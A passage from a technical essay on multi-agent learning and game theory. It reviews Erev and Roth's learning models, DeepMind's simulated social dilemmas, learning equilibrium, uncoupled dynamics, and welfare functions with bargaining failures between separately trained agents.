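The learner is more likely to choose the option with the higher score, and λ sets how strongly the difference in scores affects the choice. Dividing by S makes the learner choose more randomly when it has recently missed out on a lot.

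Erev and Roth used w = 0.45 and λ = 2.7. Both scores start at 0 and S starts at λ, so the first choice is random. Suppose the learner picks A and gets 0, when B would have given 1. B's score rises to 0.45, S falls to about 1.94, and the learner now picks B with probability 65%. If it had picked B instead, S would have fallen further and the probability of picking B next would be 69%.

With w at 0.45, the last five rounds carry 95% of the weight. An event that happens once in twenty rounds is missing from the last five about three-quarters of the time, and the learner then acts almost as if the event never happens. Erev and Roth saw the same pattern in people who break safety rules because they think an accident "won't happen to me".

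### How many observations a model is worth

Psychologists showed decades ago that people in simple games do not play exact equilibrium strategies. They proposed learning models instead, but larger data sets later contradicted those too. Erev, Roth and colleagues (2007), in *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations*, argued that a theory can fail such tests and still be useful. They asked how many pairs of people one would have to watch play a game before their average behaviour predicted the next pair's behaviour better than the theory does. They called this number the theory's equivalent number of observations.

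The formula follows from comparing two forecasts. Let V be the variance among people playing the same game. A forecast based on the average of m earlier players has an expected squared error of V + V/m. The first term is there because the next player will differ from the average one, and the second because m players give only a rough estimate of the average. If M is the theory's mean squared error, the two forecasts are equally good when

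$$m = \frac{V}{M - V}$$

To apply the measure, Erev and colleagues had a computer draw the payoffs of 40 two-player games at random. In earlier research, the accuracy of equilibrium predictions had depended heavily on which experimenters picked the games, and random drawing removed that influence. In each game, one player's chance of winning four cents equaled the other's chance of winning nothing. Each pair played one game 500 times. The researchers fitted the learning models to 30 of the games and tested them on the other ten, each played by nine pairs.

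In their reply to Shoham and colleagues, Erev and Roth reported a score of 16.7 for the learning model, with values of w and λ taken from an earlier study of people making decisions alone. Equilibrium scored 1.17, so it predicted better than watching one pair but worse than watching two. The full study gives lower scores over all 500 rounds. Essentially the same model scored 9.9 with values from the earlier study and 13.6 with values fitted to the 30 games, while equilibrium scored 0.79, which is worse than watching one pair. Equilibrium's predictions improved as the players gained experience, scoring 1.36 in the last hundred rounds.

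The measure depends on how much people's play varies, as well as on the theory. If everyone plays alike, observing one pair is very informative, so even an excellent theory will score low. The study also shows why predicting new games is a harder test than fitting games already observed. A model with five adjustable parameters fit the first 30 games most closely, but it predicted the ten new ones slightly less well than simpler models did.

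A high score does not show that people learn the way the model does. One of the theories in the comparison involves no learning and predicts fixed proportions of choices from the payoffs. For the last hundred rounds it scored 31, higher than four of the five learning models. The researchers were predicting how often people chose each option, and very different processes can produce the same frequencies. Erev and Roth conceded that their models "may shed little insight into human thinking". That limitation matters little for predicting behaviour, which was their aim and also Fudenberg and Levine's.

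### Where the simple model fails

Players cannot benefit from cooperating in games where one player's gain is the other's loss, so Erev and Roth also discussed a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players gain 1 if they both cooperate and lose 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gains 10 and the cooperator loses 10. In an early experiment by Rapoport and Chammah, people played 300 rounds with the same partner. They cooperated about 30% of the time near the start and more than half the time by the end.

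Danieli repeated the experiment for a master's thesis in 2000, with participants in groups of four. In one condition each group split into two fixed pairs, and cooperation reached 65% in the last 50 rounds. In the other, the four changed partners at random after every round, and cooperation fell to 15%.

A learner without foresight cannot produce the first result. Defecting yields 9 more than cooperating whatever the partner does, so the gap between the two scores keeps moving towards 9 and cooperation declines. This roughly matches how people behave when they keep changing partners, but cooperation moves the other way in fixed pairs, where people can reward and punish each other.

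Erev and Roth took this as a sign that reciprocity and teaching quickly lose their influence as the number of agents grows. But in both conditions, people played in pairs within groups of four. Only the matching differed, and Erev and Roth noted that matching matters. In another experiment they cite, players changed partners every ten rounds and learned to cooperate early in each set of ten and defect towards the end. A better statement is that simple models work when a player's choice has little effect on how others treat them later. In Danieli's reshuffled groups, a player still had a one-in-three chance of meeting the same partner in the next round, which was evidently too low to sustain much cooperation.

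The models are also less accurate when people see only the payoff of the option they chose. A simulated learner that gets a bad result from a risky option then tends to avoid it and never discovers that it is usually good. People do this much less often, apparently because they explore more when exploring is likely to help. Erev and Roth expected the problem to be smaller in groups whose members can observe one another, as when drivers hear how long other routes took.

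### Simulated dilemmas

A decade later, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, began to call some of their work descriptive. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) asked "what social effects emerge when each agent uses a particular learning rule?" rather than the prescriptive question of what each agent should do. Their rule was Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table of scores. The network lets a program learn from images of a game.

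Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma takes a single move, but outside game theory it usually takes a series of actions that an agent has to learn to carry out. Leibo and colleagues therefore built stochastic games, which they called sequential social dilemmas, in which cooperation and defection are whole strategies.

In Gathering, two agents collect apples, which reappear after a delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits temporarily remove the other agent from the game. Hitting earns no reward, so an agent's only reason to do it is to have the apples to itself. The agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarce or when removal lasted longer.

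In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a set distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or the distance was greater. Some learned to find each other before hunting, while others found the prey and waited for their partner.

Leibo and colleagues then reduced each game to a payoff table. They took agents trained in conditions that led to more or less cooperative behaviour, paired them in every combination and averaged their rewards. Most of the social dilemmas they found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas, as were some versions of Wolfpack. Yet larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and in Wolfpack, hunting together is harder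 to learn than hunting alone. The larger networks helped agents learn the harder behaviour in each game, but the payoff table does not show how hard a behaviour is to learn.

In these games, more patient agents (those with a higher discount factor) defected more readily, even though a high discount factor makes cooperation easier to sustain in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Gathering, this is likely because the reward for removing a rival comes only later.

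In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) explicitly adopted the descriptive agenda of Shoham and colleagues. They studied a resource that, like a fishery, anyone can use and overuse can destroy. Twelve agents harvest apples that grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. At each step, an apple has a 10% chance of regrowing in a bare spot with more than four apples around it. If there are none around it, the spot stays bare for the rest of that game. The agents can also hit one another with a beam that removes the target for 25 steps.

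One agent's reward is a poor guide to how the group is doing, so Perolat and colleagues tracked four group measures. Efficiency is the group's total harvest, and equality is based on the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Sustainability is how late in the game agents collect their apples on average. Peace is higher when agents spend less time removed from play.

The group passed through three phases. For about 900 games the agents harvested poorly and apples stayed plentiful. Then they became good enough to strip the orchard midway through each game, and at the worst point they gathered less than half as much as they had when moving at random. After about 1,500 games they began to recover, because they had learned to hit one another with the beam. This kept some agents out of play at all times, so the apples could regrow. The harvest rose slightly above its original level,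 but the group became less peaceful. In a version without the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably.

When only one agent had the beam, it took over a territory, kept the others out and harvested there sustainably, while the other eleven generally exhausted the rest of the map. When all twelve had it, inequality was greatest on maps whose regions were easy to defend. The first agent to learn to guard a region could take most of the rewards for a long time.

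### What the simulations describe

Neither 2017 paper tested its agents against new data from people or animals. Perolat and colleagues noted that people in a similar laboratory game had also divided the resource into territories, but they compared people and agents only in words. They called their model "reductionist" and listed things people do that their agents cannot, such as bargaining, building consensus and appealing to local officials.

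It is also unclear which population the agents were supposed to represent. Leibo and colleagues wrote that their type of algorithm is a leading candidate theory of how animals form habits, so the model covers only cooperation that arises from habit. In *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a DeepMind announcement from the same year, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) described the agents as an approximation to "homo economicus", the perfectly rational person of economic theory, and hoped to test policies on systems of agents "both human and artificial". Habit and perfect rationality are very different, and the results on network size fit perfect rationality badly, since a perfectly rational player would have no trouble learning to aim.

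The simulations directly support a claim about the algorithm, that agents learning by this rule behave this way in this game. The runs are the data for that claim. Researchers still have to repeat them and vary the settings, because a result can depend on details that seem unimportant. For example, the proof about Q-learners in the first section depended on the scores they started with. The 2017 papers varied several settings, and they are sound as studies of an algorithm.

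A simulation can support a hypothesis about people by showing that a proposed cause is sufficient. Psychologists disagree about whether people favour their own group because of an inborn tendency or because of experience, and the two are hard to separate in adults, who have all had years of experience. In *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior*, Köster, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2025) trained red and blue agents that started with no preferences in a game where colour made no difference to rewards. Agents that had spent more time with their own colour came to prefer it. The bias faded after enough rewarding contact with the other colour, but seeing the other agents through a barrier did not remove it.

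Köster and colleagues call their simulation a "null-model", a baseline for what general learning can produce without any built-in group bias. The simulation weakens the argument that favouritism must be inborn because nothing else could explain it. To find out how much of human favouritism comes from familiarity, researchers would need data on people whose contact with other groups differs.

*Collective cooperative intelligence* recommends multi-agent reinforcement learning as a common framework for hypotheses about how cognition leads to cooperation. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), including Leibo, wrote that laboratory experiments with people had not yet supported models of this kind. They set out to provide such an experiment.

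One experiment used Clean Up, a game in which five players collect apples that grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. Cleaning takes time away from picking, so each player would rather leave it to the others. The 120 participants played seven games in which everyone had a different colour and could see how much each player had recently cleaned, and seven in which the other players all looked alike and their contributions were hidden. People cleaned more and earned more when they could identify one another. They also took turns at the river more, and the groups that did so most tended to earn most.

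Most learning programs do not cooperate in Clean Up at all, so Hughes and colleagues gave theirs a concern for reputation. If c is an agent's recent cleaning and c̄ is the group average, the agent receives an extra reward of

$$-\alpha\,\max(\bar{c}-c,\,0)\;-\;\beta\,\max(c-\bar{c},\,0)$$

with α around 2.7 and β around 0.18. Both terms are penalties, and doing less than average costs the agent about fifteen times as much as doing more than average by the same amount. To imitate anonymity, the researchers added heavy noise to what agents could observe about contributions. The agents then showed the same differences as the people, with more cleaning, higher earnings and more turn-taking when they could identify one another.

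Some of this agreement is built in, because the extra reward depends on information about contributions. Unsurprisingly, agents cleaned less when that information was unreliable. The turn-taking is better evidence, because nothing in the extra reward favours it over dividing the river into territories. Hughes and colleagues suggest that turn-taking is easier to discover because a cleaner who walks back to the orchard is a visible sign that the river will soon need attention.

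The human data also help researchers choose between models. Earlier researchers had made agents clean by other means, such as penalising them for earning far more than the rest or rewarding them for matching others' helpfulness. Hughes and colleagues argue that anonymity should not affect those agents, because their motives do not depend on who is who. If that is right, the experiment counts against the earlier models as accounts of human behaviour, even though they all produce cooperation. The team does not claim that concern for reputation is the only explanation.

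The experiment provides less evidence about how people learn. Each agent trained for 100 million steps, the equivalent of 100,000 games, before the researchers measured its behaviour. The people had a tutorial and 14 games of about two minutes each. The two versions of Clean Up also had different rates of apple growth and pollution, partly because people react more slowly than programs. The researchers checked that both versions were social dilemmas, but the comparison can show only that anonymity changes the behaviour of people and programs in the same direction. A stricter test would be to fix the model in advance, predict how much people clean in a new version of the game and score the prediction as Erev and colleagues did.

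Researchers can also compare what happens inside the brains of animals and the networks of artificial agents. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, trained pairs of mice to poke their noses into separate ports within 0.75 seconds of each other for a shared reward. After training, 76% of the pairs did so more often than chance. They did worse with an opaque divider between them, which suggests that they had been watching each other. The team also trained pairs of artificial agents on a similar task in a simulated space. Both mice and agents learned to wait for their partner, and the brains and networks both represented information about the partner. Cooperation got worse when the team disrupted the relevant brain region in mice or the network units that encoded decisions to hold or proceed.

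Jiang and colleagues conclude that any intelligent system needs these features to cooperate in real time. One kind of animal and one kind of network are not much evidence for a claim this general. The task itself may explain the similarity, since it is hard to act at the same moment as a partner without keeping track of the partner and sometimes waiting.

More detailed records of behaviour can separate processes that lead to the same reward. In *A Novel Cooperative Behavior Assay in Rats Reveals Distinct Social Coordination Strategies*, Shukla, Rivera and colleagues (2026) rewarded pairs of rats for visiting matching places in two facing mazes. Sometimes one rat followed the other. Ordinary rats could also anticipate their partner and move at the same time, but rats with a mutation that models Fragile X syndrome, a genetic condition linked to autism, could not. A model that predicted only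 the number of matches would not distinguish following from anticipating.

The simulations could also be treated as forecasts of how deployed AI systems will treat one another. Supporting such a forecast requires evidence from those systems, or from agents built and trained in the same way and facing the partners they will meet in use. The 2017 agents had small networks, started from random settings and learned a single game by trial and error. Pricing programs that learn from their own sales are fairly similar, and researchers could check a forecast about them against actual prices. Assistants built on language models are much less similar, because they learn from a vast amount of human writing before they meet another agent. Researchers can experiment on these assistants directly. A forecast also has to cover what developers will do, because a company whose agents began stripping a shared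 resource might retrain them or limit what they could take.

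## Equilibrium and welfare as standards for outcomes

An accurate description of how agents learn does not establish whether their behaviour is stable or whether its results are good. Researchers call both questions "normative", but answering them requires different standards.

### Learning rules in equilibrium

Shoham and colleagues criticised the usual test of a learning rule, which is whether play settles into an equilibrium when everyone uses the rule. In *Efficient learning equilibrium*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004) asked instead whether the rules themselves are in equilibrium.

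Brafman and Tennenholtz start from the position of a designer. Somebody has to choose an agent's learning rule, and other designers are choosing rules for the agents it will meet, so the choice is itself a move in a game. Let U₁(M, π, ρ) be the first agent's long-run average payoff in the repeated game M when it uses rule π and the other agent uses rule ρ. The two rules are in equilibrium if, for all alternatives π′ and ρ′,

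$$U_1(M,\pi',\rho)\le U_1(M,\pi,\rho)\quad\text{and}\quad U_2(M,\pi,\rho')\le U_2(M,\pi,\rho)$$

This has to hold for every game M in the class under study, because the agents do not know the payoffs when they start.

"Efficient" adds a condition about speed. If both agents keep to their rules, each must soon average nearly what it would get in a Nash equilibrium of a single round. If one agent departs from its rule, it must soon have gained almost nothing by doing so. "Soon" means within a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the number of actions and the precision demanded, because a punishment that took exponentially many rounds to arrive would not deter anyone.

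Brafman and Tennenholtz then construct a pair of rules that meets these conditions. Each player can see both players' moves and payoffs. If each has k actions, they first try all k² combinations in a fixed order. In the prisoner's dilemma this takes four rounds, in which one player cooperates twice and then defects twice while the other alternates. Both players then know the payoff table, so they calculate an equilibrium of the single-round game and play it from then on.

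If one player deviates from the prescribed strategy, the other stops pursuing its own payoff and tries to hold the deviator's down. This is difficult early on, when the punisher has seen only part of the payoff table. It therefore assumes that every unseen combination of moves gives the deviator the lowest possible payoff, plays the best mix of moves on that assumption, and corrects the table whenever a new combination comes up. Over any long enough stretch of play, the punisher either holds the deviator to roughly what the deviator could have guaranteed itself or discovers a new entry, which can happen at most k² times.

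The construction works for every two-player repeated game in which the players see each other's payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, it leads to permanent mutual defection, the only equilibrium of a single round. Brafman and Tennenholtz also give a version that aims for the highest total payoff and lets players pay each other to make it worthwhile for both. Under this version, two players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate, and the threat of punishment deters them from defecting.

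Seeing the other player's payoffs turns out to be essential. Suppose the row player sees only its own payoffs and the other's moves, and could be in either of these games:

| | Game A: Left | Game A: Right | Game B: Left | Game B: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 6, 0 | 0, 100 | 6, 9 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 5, −100 | 1, 500 | 5, 11 | 1, 10 |

The row player's payoffs are the same in both games, so it cannot tell them apart. The only equilibrium is Down and Right in game A, and Up and Left in game B. In game B, the column player can get 10 instead of 9 by behaving as if the game were A, which leaves the row player with 1 instead of 6. Any pair of rules that reaches the equilibrium of each game therefore gives the column player a reason to deviate. This problem does not arise in team games, because a player who knows its own payoff knows everyone's.

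### The objection that this assumes the answer

In 1993, Fudenberg and Kreps rejected the assumption that learning rules are in equilibrium, and Fudenberg and Levine restated their reasons in the 2007 exchange. A theory that starts with learning rules already in equilibrium assumes the kind of thing economists want it to explain. Fudenberg and Levine also argued, in a programmer's terms, that such an equilibrium jointly restricts how all the learners start out, and that there is no reason to expect anyone to have set them up that way.

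The best reply is in the opening pages of Brafman and Tennenholtz. Economists had wanted to show that people following simple rules would reach equilibrium, and they could reasonably assume that everyone uses similar rules, because people are built alike. But software agents from different companies need not be alike, and each company chooses its agent's rule deliberately. A company deciding whether to adopt a rule wants to know whether it could do better with another one. The equilibrium test checks this even if nobody has explained how companies would arrive at the rule on their own.

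This is a good defence of equilibrium as advice, but the advice applies only if the other company has chosen the matching rule. Many pairs of rules match, since any equilibrium of the single-round game can serve as the basis for one, so when a game has several equilibria, the two agents also need the same procedure for selecting among them. If one agent were an ordinary Q-learner that did not know the opening script, its partner would treat it as a deviator and punish it indefinitely.

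Brafman and Tennenholtz suggest that a mediator with no power of enforcement could tell the agents which algorithms to use. An industry body that published a protocol could be that mediator, and the equilibrium property would then explain why companies keep to the protocol. Without such a body, Fudenberg and Levine's question of how the rules came to match is still open. Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz later describe a more robust version of the idea for auctions in *Robust Learning Equilibrium*.

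### Prediction or advice

In the early 1980s, statisticians and game theorists were already arguing about whether an equilibrium is a prediction of what players will do or advice about what they should do. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, complained that the search for "solution concepts" had obscured the difference between the two.

The philosopher Isaac Levi summarises their argument in *Prediction, deliberation, and correlated equilibrium* (1997). A player should estimate the probability of each of the opponent's moves from the available evidence, then pick the move with the highest expected payoff. No principle of rationality fixes those estimates. In particular, a rational player need not believe that the opponent is rational, because that is an empirical question. Rational players may therefore not reach an equilibrium.

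In the game of opera and football, two people want to go out together, but the first prefers football and the second prefers opera. Suppose each is confident that the other will give way. The first goes to the match and the second goes to the opera, so both get a payoff of 0, even though neither made a mistake in reasoning from belief to choice.

Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, replied that game theory's solution concepts define rational play among people who expect rational play from each other. If the players are rational and know it, he argued, ignoring those concepts discards important information. He thought the concepts useful even for less rational players, as a guide to sensible expectations. Kadane and Larkey returned to the subject in *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts* (1983). They thought the confusion was holding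 back both useful advice and accurate prediction, and they blamed it partly on researchers' poor methods for checking their models.

Harsanyi was right that an opponent's rationality is evidence about what the opponent will do, but it is often not enough evidence. Two rational people could both choose opera or both choose football, and neither can work out which from the other's rationality alone. Fudenberg and Levine point to a long literature showing that players may fail to reach equilibrium even when their rationality is common knowledge. They add that Nash recognised that players generally need some way to coordinate their expectations.

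Later theorists tried to derive a solution concept from Kadane and Larkey's starting point. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, supposed that players treat uncertainty about each other like any other uncertainty, maximise their expected payoffs, and all know this about one another. Aumann also assumed a common prior, meaning that players' probabilities differ only because they have different information. Under these assumptions, the outcome must be a correlated equilibrium, in which players receive recommendations that may depend on a shared random event, and nobody gains by ignoring theirs. For example, the couple could toss a coin each weekend to choose between opera and football, which is a correlated equilibrium with an average payoff of 3.5 each.

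This argument depends heavily on the common prior, an assumption that Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls controversial. Two people may each expect the other to give way even if no difference in their information explains why their expectations differ. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, replaced the assumption with a condition about betting. A player who chooses one move over another reveals a willingness to accept a bet that pays the difference between the two moves' payoffs. An outsider could combine bets of this kind from all the players. If the outsider can never lose and wins when a certain outcome occurs, players who produce that outcome have collectively given money away. Nau and McCardle proved that the outcomes no outsider can exploit in this way are exactly those that have some chance of occurring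 in a correlated equilibrium.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only outcome that meets this condition. In the game of opera and football, every outcome meets it, because one equilibrium has both people choosing at random and any combination can occur, including each going out alone. Even this demanding idea of group rationality therefore does not determine where the couple should go.

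### What learning can and cannot reach

Players who do not reach equilibrium by reasoning alone might reach it through experience. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves a limit on this. Under uncoupled dynamics, the way each player adjusts their strategy may depend on their own payoffs and on what everyone is currently doing, but not on the other players' payoffs. Nearly all the learning rules that economists study are uncoupled, since people can usually see what others do more easily than why they do it.

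Their theorem covers rules that adjust strategies smoothly and continuously in response to the players' current strategies. It shows that, for some games, no uncoupled rule of this kind can guarantee convergence to equilibrium both in the game itself and in all games with nearly the same payoffs. Each of their example games has only one equilibrium, so the difficulty does not come from choosing among several.

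One example has three players in a circle. Each picks one of two options and wants to differ from the next player round. In equilibrium, everyone picks each option half the time. If player 3's payoffs change slightly, the equilibrium requires a slightly different probability from player 1, because player 3 is the one trying to differ from player 1. But player 1 cannot see player 3's payoffs. Suppose the other two are at one half and player 1 is at 0.52. This may be an error, or it may be exactly what equilibrium requires, so player 1 has to leave it alone in both cases. The same goes for the others. Write xᵢ for player i's probability and Fᵢ for the rate at which player i changes it. At the equilibrium,

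$$\frac{\partial F_1}{\partial x_1}=\frac{\partial F_2}{\partial x_2}=\frac{\partial F_3}{\partial x_3}=0$$

Play can settle back after every small disturbance only if the sum of these three numbers is negative. Their sum is zero, so some disturbances will grow.

The proof does not assume that players are rational or trying to improve their payoffs, because their lack of information is enough to establish the result. Uncoupled rules still converge to equilibrium in several special families of games, including two-player zero-sum games, where a player can infer the opponent's payoffs from their own. In general games, they can lead to correlated equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell suggest, half seriously, a law of conservation under which coordination must appear either in the type of equilibrium or in how players reach it.

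*The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning* (2007), the economist Peyton Young's reply to Shoham and colleagues, gives further results on what learning can and cannot achieve. One, by Foster and Young, concerns players who try to predict each other in a repeated game where each payoff is drawn independently at random from a continuous range before play starts. The players are perfectly rational, look ahead and discount the future. They know their own payoffs, and their forecasts do not depend on the other players' payoffs. With positive probability, at least one player never learns to predict the others, even on average, and play does not converge to any equilibrium of the repeated game. If the range is narrow enough, this is certain. Each player's behaviour depends on payoffs that the others have to infer from that behaviour, and the others keep changing their own behaviour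 in response.

The result can fail if the players know that the payoffs come from a finite list, or if they only approximately optimise. Young thought it was realistic to assume that players don't know the payoffs but unrealistic to assume that they optimise perfectly, so it made sense to relax the assumption of perfect optimisation.

In a method called hypothesis testing, each player guesses at random that the opponent is using some fixed mix of moves, and plays nearly the best reply. From time to time, the player compares the guess with a long sample of the opponent's actual moves, and picks a new guess at random if the two differ by too much. With gradually longer samples and stricter tests, play converges in probability to the set of Nash equilibria in any finite game.

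Regret testing requires no guess about the opponent. The player picks a mix of actions at random, uses it for a while and then checks whether some single action would have earned noticeably more. If so, the player picks a new mix at random, and otherwise keeps the old one. With suitable settings, two such players spend almost all their time in an approximate equilibrium, where neither could gain more than a small amount by switching. Benchmark designers use the size of that possible gain as a score.

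These rules are uncoupled, but they do not contradict the 2003 theorem because they jump at random instead of adjusting smoothly. Hart and Mas-Colell also showed, as Young reports, that no uncoupled rules relying only on a fixed number of recent rounds can make play converge with certainty to equilibrium, or even close to it, in every game. When a game has an equilibrium without random play, however, players can find one by remembering just the last two rounds, according to Hart and Mas-Colell in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*.

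The positive results show that equilibrium is reachable, but they are weak support for using it to predict behaviour. The players find an equilibrium by trying things at random until nobody has a reason to continue, and Young gives no evidence that people do this. The results are also weak as advice to a designer, who needs to know how long the search will take. Brafman and Tennenholtz do guarantee speed, but their agents see each other's payoffs, so their rules are not uncoupled. In both their counterexample with games A and B and the theorem on uncoupled rules, the obstacle is that players do not know each other's payoffs.

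Young also describes a weaker standard that simple rules can meet. Under regret matching, a player chooses among actions that would have done better in the past, with probabilities proportional to how much better each would have done. When everyone does this, the overall pattern of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others carried on as before. Young conjectured that this might describe people in experiments, but knew of no systematic test.

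### Three ways to rank outcomes

A standard for good outcomes needs some way to combine what different parties get, which is the job of a welfare function. Suppose two agents receive V₁ and V₂ if they reach an agreement, and d₁ and d₂ if they fail to. Three common rules are

$$\text{utilitarian: } V_1+V_2 \qquad \text{egalitarian: } \min(V_1-d_1,\;V_2-d_2) \qquad \text{Nash: } (V_1-d_1)(V_2-d_2)$$

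The utilitarian rule picks the agreement that gives the two agents the highest total gain. The egalitarian rule picks the one that makes the smaller gain as large as possible. The Nash bargaining rule picks the one with the highest product of the two gains, which favours large totals but penalises unequal splits. (Nash proposed this rule separately from the Nash equilibrium.) All three rules count only the parties to the agreement, so an outcome that ranks highly under them may still harm outsiders.

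Suppose the agents can agree on payoffs of 8 and 2, or on payoffs of 5 and 4. If they disagree, both get 0.

| | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| **(8, 2)** | 10 | 2 | 16 |
| **(5, 4)** | 9 | 4 | 20 |

The utilitarian rule selects the first agreement, and the other two select the second. Both choices can be defended on principle. All three rules are impartial, so swapping the agents' names makes no difference. None of them selects an agreement when another is better for one agent and no worse for the other.

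Stastny and colleagues list further properties that separate the rules. The Nash rule does not depend on the units in which each agent's payoffs are measured. If the second agent's payoffs are measured in units a tenth of the size, 2 and 4 become 20 and 40. The products are now 160 and 200, so the Nash rule still selects the second agreement. The sums are 28 and 45, so the utilitarian rule switches to the second agreement, and the minimums are 8 and 5, so the egalitarian rule switches to the first. These two rules make sense only if the agents' payoffs are comparable.

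The Nash rule also has a drawback, because it can leave an agent worse off when one of that agent's options improves. If the only change is that the first agreement improves from (8, 2) to (8, 3), its product rises to 24 and the Nash rule switches to it, so the second agent gets 3 instead of 4. The egalitarian rule stays with (5, 4). No rule on the list has every property that theorists have found attractive, so people who have thought carefully about fairness can still favour different ones.

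Suppose one company builds the first agent to follow the utilitarian rule, and another builds the second to follow the egalitarian rule. The first agent holds out for (8, 2) and the second for (5, 4), so both get 0. Every rule in the table ranks this outcome below both agreements. It is also not an equilibrium, since either agent would gain by accepting the other's choice. Yet each agent is cooperative by its own standard and would have reached a good agreement with a copy of itself.

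Side payments could solve the problem. If the agents choose (8, 2) and the first pays 3 to the second, each has 5. This gives a sum of 10, a minimum of 5 and a product of 25, so it is at least as good as either original agreement under all three rules. Side payments require a currency that both agents value equally and an agreement on the payment. The utilitarian rule cannot determine the payment, because every division of the 10 has the same sum.

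### Cooperative agents that fail with each other

Stastny and colleagues studied this failure in learning programs. They had in mind companies that train agents separately and then release them to interact. They define a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria where the parties disagree about which is best. An equilibrium is Pareto-optimal if no one can do better without someone else doing worse. Normative disagreement arises when the parties train their agents on inconsistent welfare functions.

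A bargaining problem is symmetric if swapping the two players' payoffs in any available pair gives another available pair, as in the game of opera and football. If the players can toss a coin that both see, every impartial welfare function recommends doing so, so players with different welfare functions can still agree. Asymmetric problems are harder because impartial welfare functions can disagree. The paper's simplest example gives the players 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 each if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing otherwise. Maximising the sum of payoffs favours Bach, maximising the minimum favours Stravinsky, and maximising the product favours a coin toss between the two. Welfare functions can still exclude some demands. If the choice were between (15, 10) and (1, 11), the second player might want the latter, but no impartial welfare function would support it.

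The team compared two games that have a single obvious way to cooperate with two asymmetric bargaining problems. The first two were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which agents on a grid can take each other's coins. The bargaining problems were the repeated Bach or Stravinsky game and a modified Coin Game. In the modified game, some coins require both agents to step on them together. Collecting these coins gives the highest total payoff but benefits one agent more. The other agent can collect certain coins alone to even out the payoffs.

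They used two kinds of learner. The first was the opponent-aware learner from the first section, which takes account of how its behaviour affects its partner's next learning step. The second was a version of tit-for-tat for complex games. It learns a cooperative strategy that maximises a chosen welfare function, and another strategy for punishing a partner who departs from the cooperative one. They used two welfare functions for this learner, the total payoff and the total payoff minus a penalty for inequality.

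Each pair of agents scored 0 if they completely failed to cooperate and 1 if the outcome was ideal under at least one of the welfare functions. This measure is generous because it does not favour either principle. In the games with one way to cooperate, agents trained separately usually cooperated. In the bargaining problems, separately trained agents with the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those with different welfare functions did much worse.

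The opponent-aware learners had no explicit welfare function, but those from different training runs of the Bach or Stravinsky game settled on different agreements and then failed to coordinate when paired. A developer can therefore create a normative disagreement without choosing a norm. The evidence from the modified Coin Game is weaker because nearly all of these learners settled on fairly equal shares there, so the researchers had to sort them into groups by small differences.

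Stastny and colleagues proposed norm-adaptive agents, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. Their version gives the tit-for-tat learner a list of acceptable welfare functions. If its partner seems to be following a different function on the list, the agent picks again from the list at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the functions on the list. The table below shows the scores in the modified Coin Game, with rows and columns standing for the two players' positions.

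| | Total | Total minus inequality | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Total minus inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Making one agent flexible raised the worst score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible. The mismatch was harmful in only one direction, since the pair scored 0.92 when the agents swapped rules. The trouble probably starts when the agent that benefits more from the shared coins tries to maximise the total. It then treats the other's attempts to even out the payoffs as defection and punishes them, a mistake that the team did observe. In the opposite arrangement, each agent follows the rule that favours its partner, and neither does anything the other would punish. This would not help in the choice between (8, 2) and (5, 4), where two agents that each gave way would still fail to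 coordinate.

A flexible agent, which accepts either rule, will end up following the inequality-averse one whenever its partner accepts nothing else. In the example, a flexible first agent gets 5 with a stubborn egalitarian partner, while a stubborn utilitarian gets 8 with a flexible partner. Each company therefore has some reason to build a stubborn agent, but if both do, both get nothing.

Stastny and colleagues argue that better design cannot remove this tension entirely. Suppose that both agreements are equilibria and that each agent follows the strategy for the agreement it prefers. The first agent can get at most 5. If it got more, it would gain by deviating from the (5, 4) agreement, so that agreement would not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the second agent can get at most 2. A strategy that achieves more than this against a partner with a different rule cannot be part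 of an equilibrium, and other agents can exploit it. An agent that is safe from exploitation therefore has to accept some losses when it meets such a partner.

The experiments also gave the agents advantages that companies may not have. Each agent knew its partner's rewards, which a competitor has reasons to hide or misstate. The researchers wrote the list of acceptable rules by hand and programmed the procedure for switching between them. They suggest training agents to deliberate together about principles, perhaps by comparing properties such as independence from units. They also point out that agents may disagree about facts as well as fairness, so two agents with the same welfare function but different beliefs could still prefer different agreements.

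## Designing agents that do well

What a designer should program depends first on how many of the agents the designer controls. Knowing which outcomes are stable and which are fair is not enough to decide.

### A team and a lone agent

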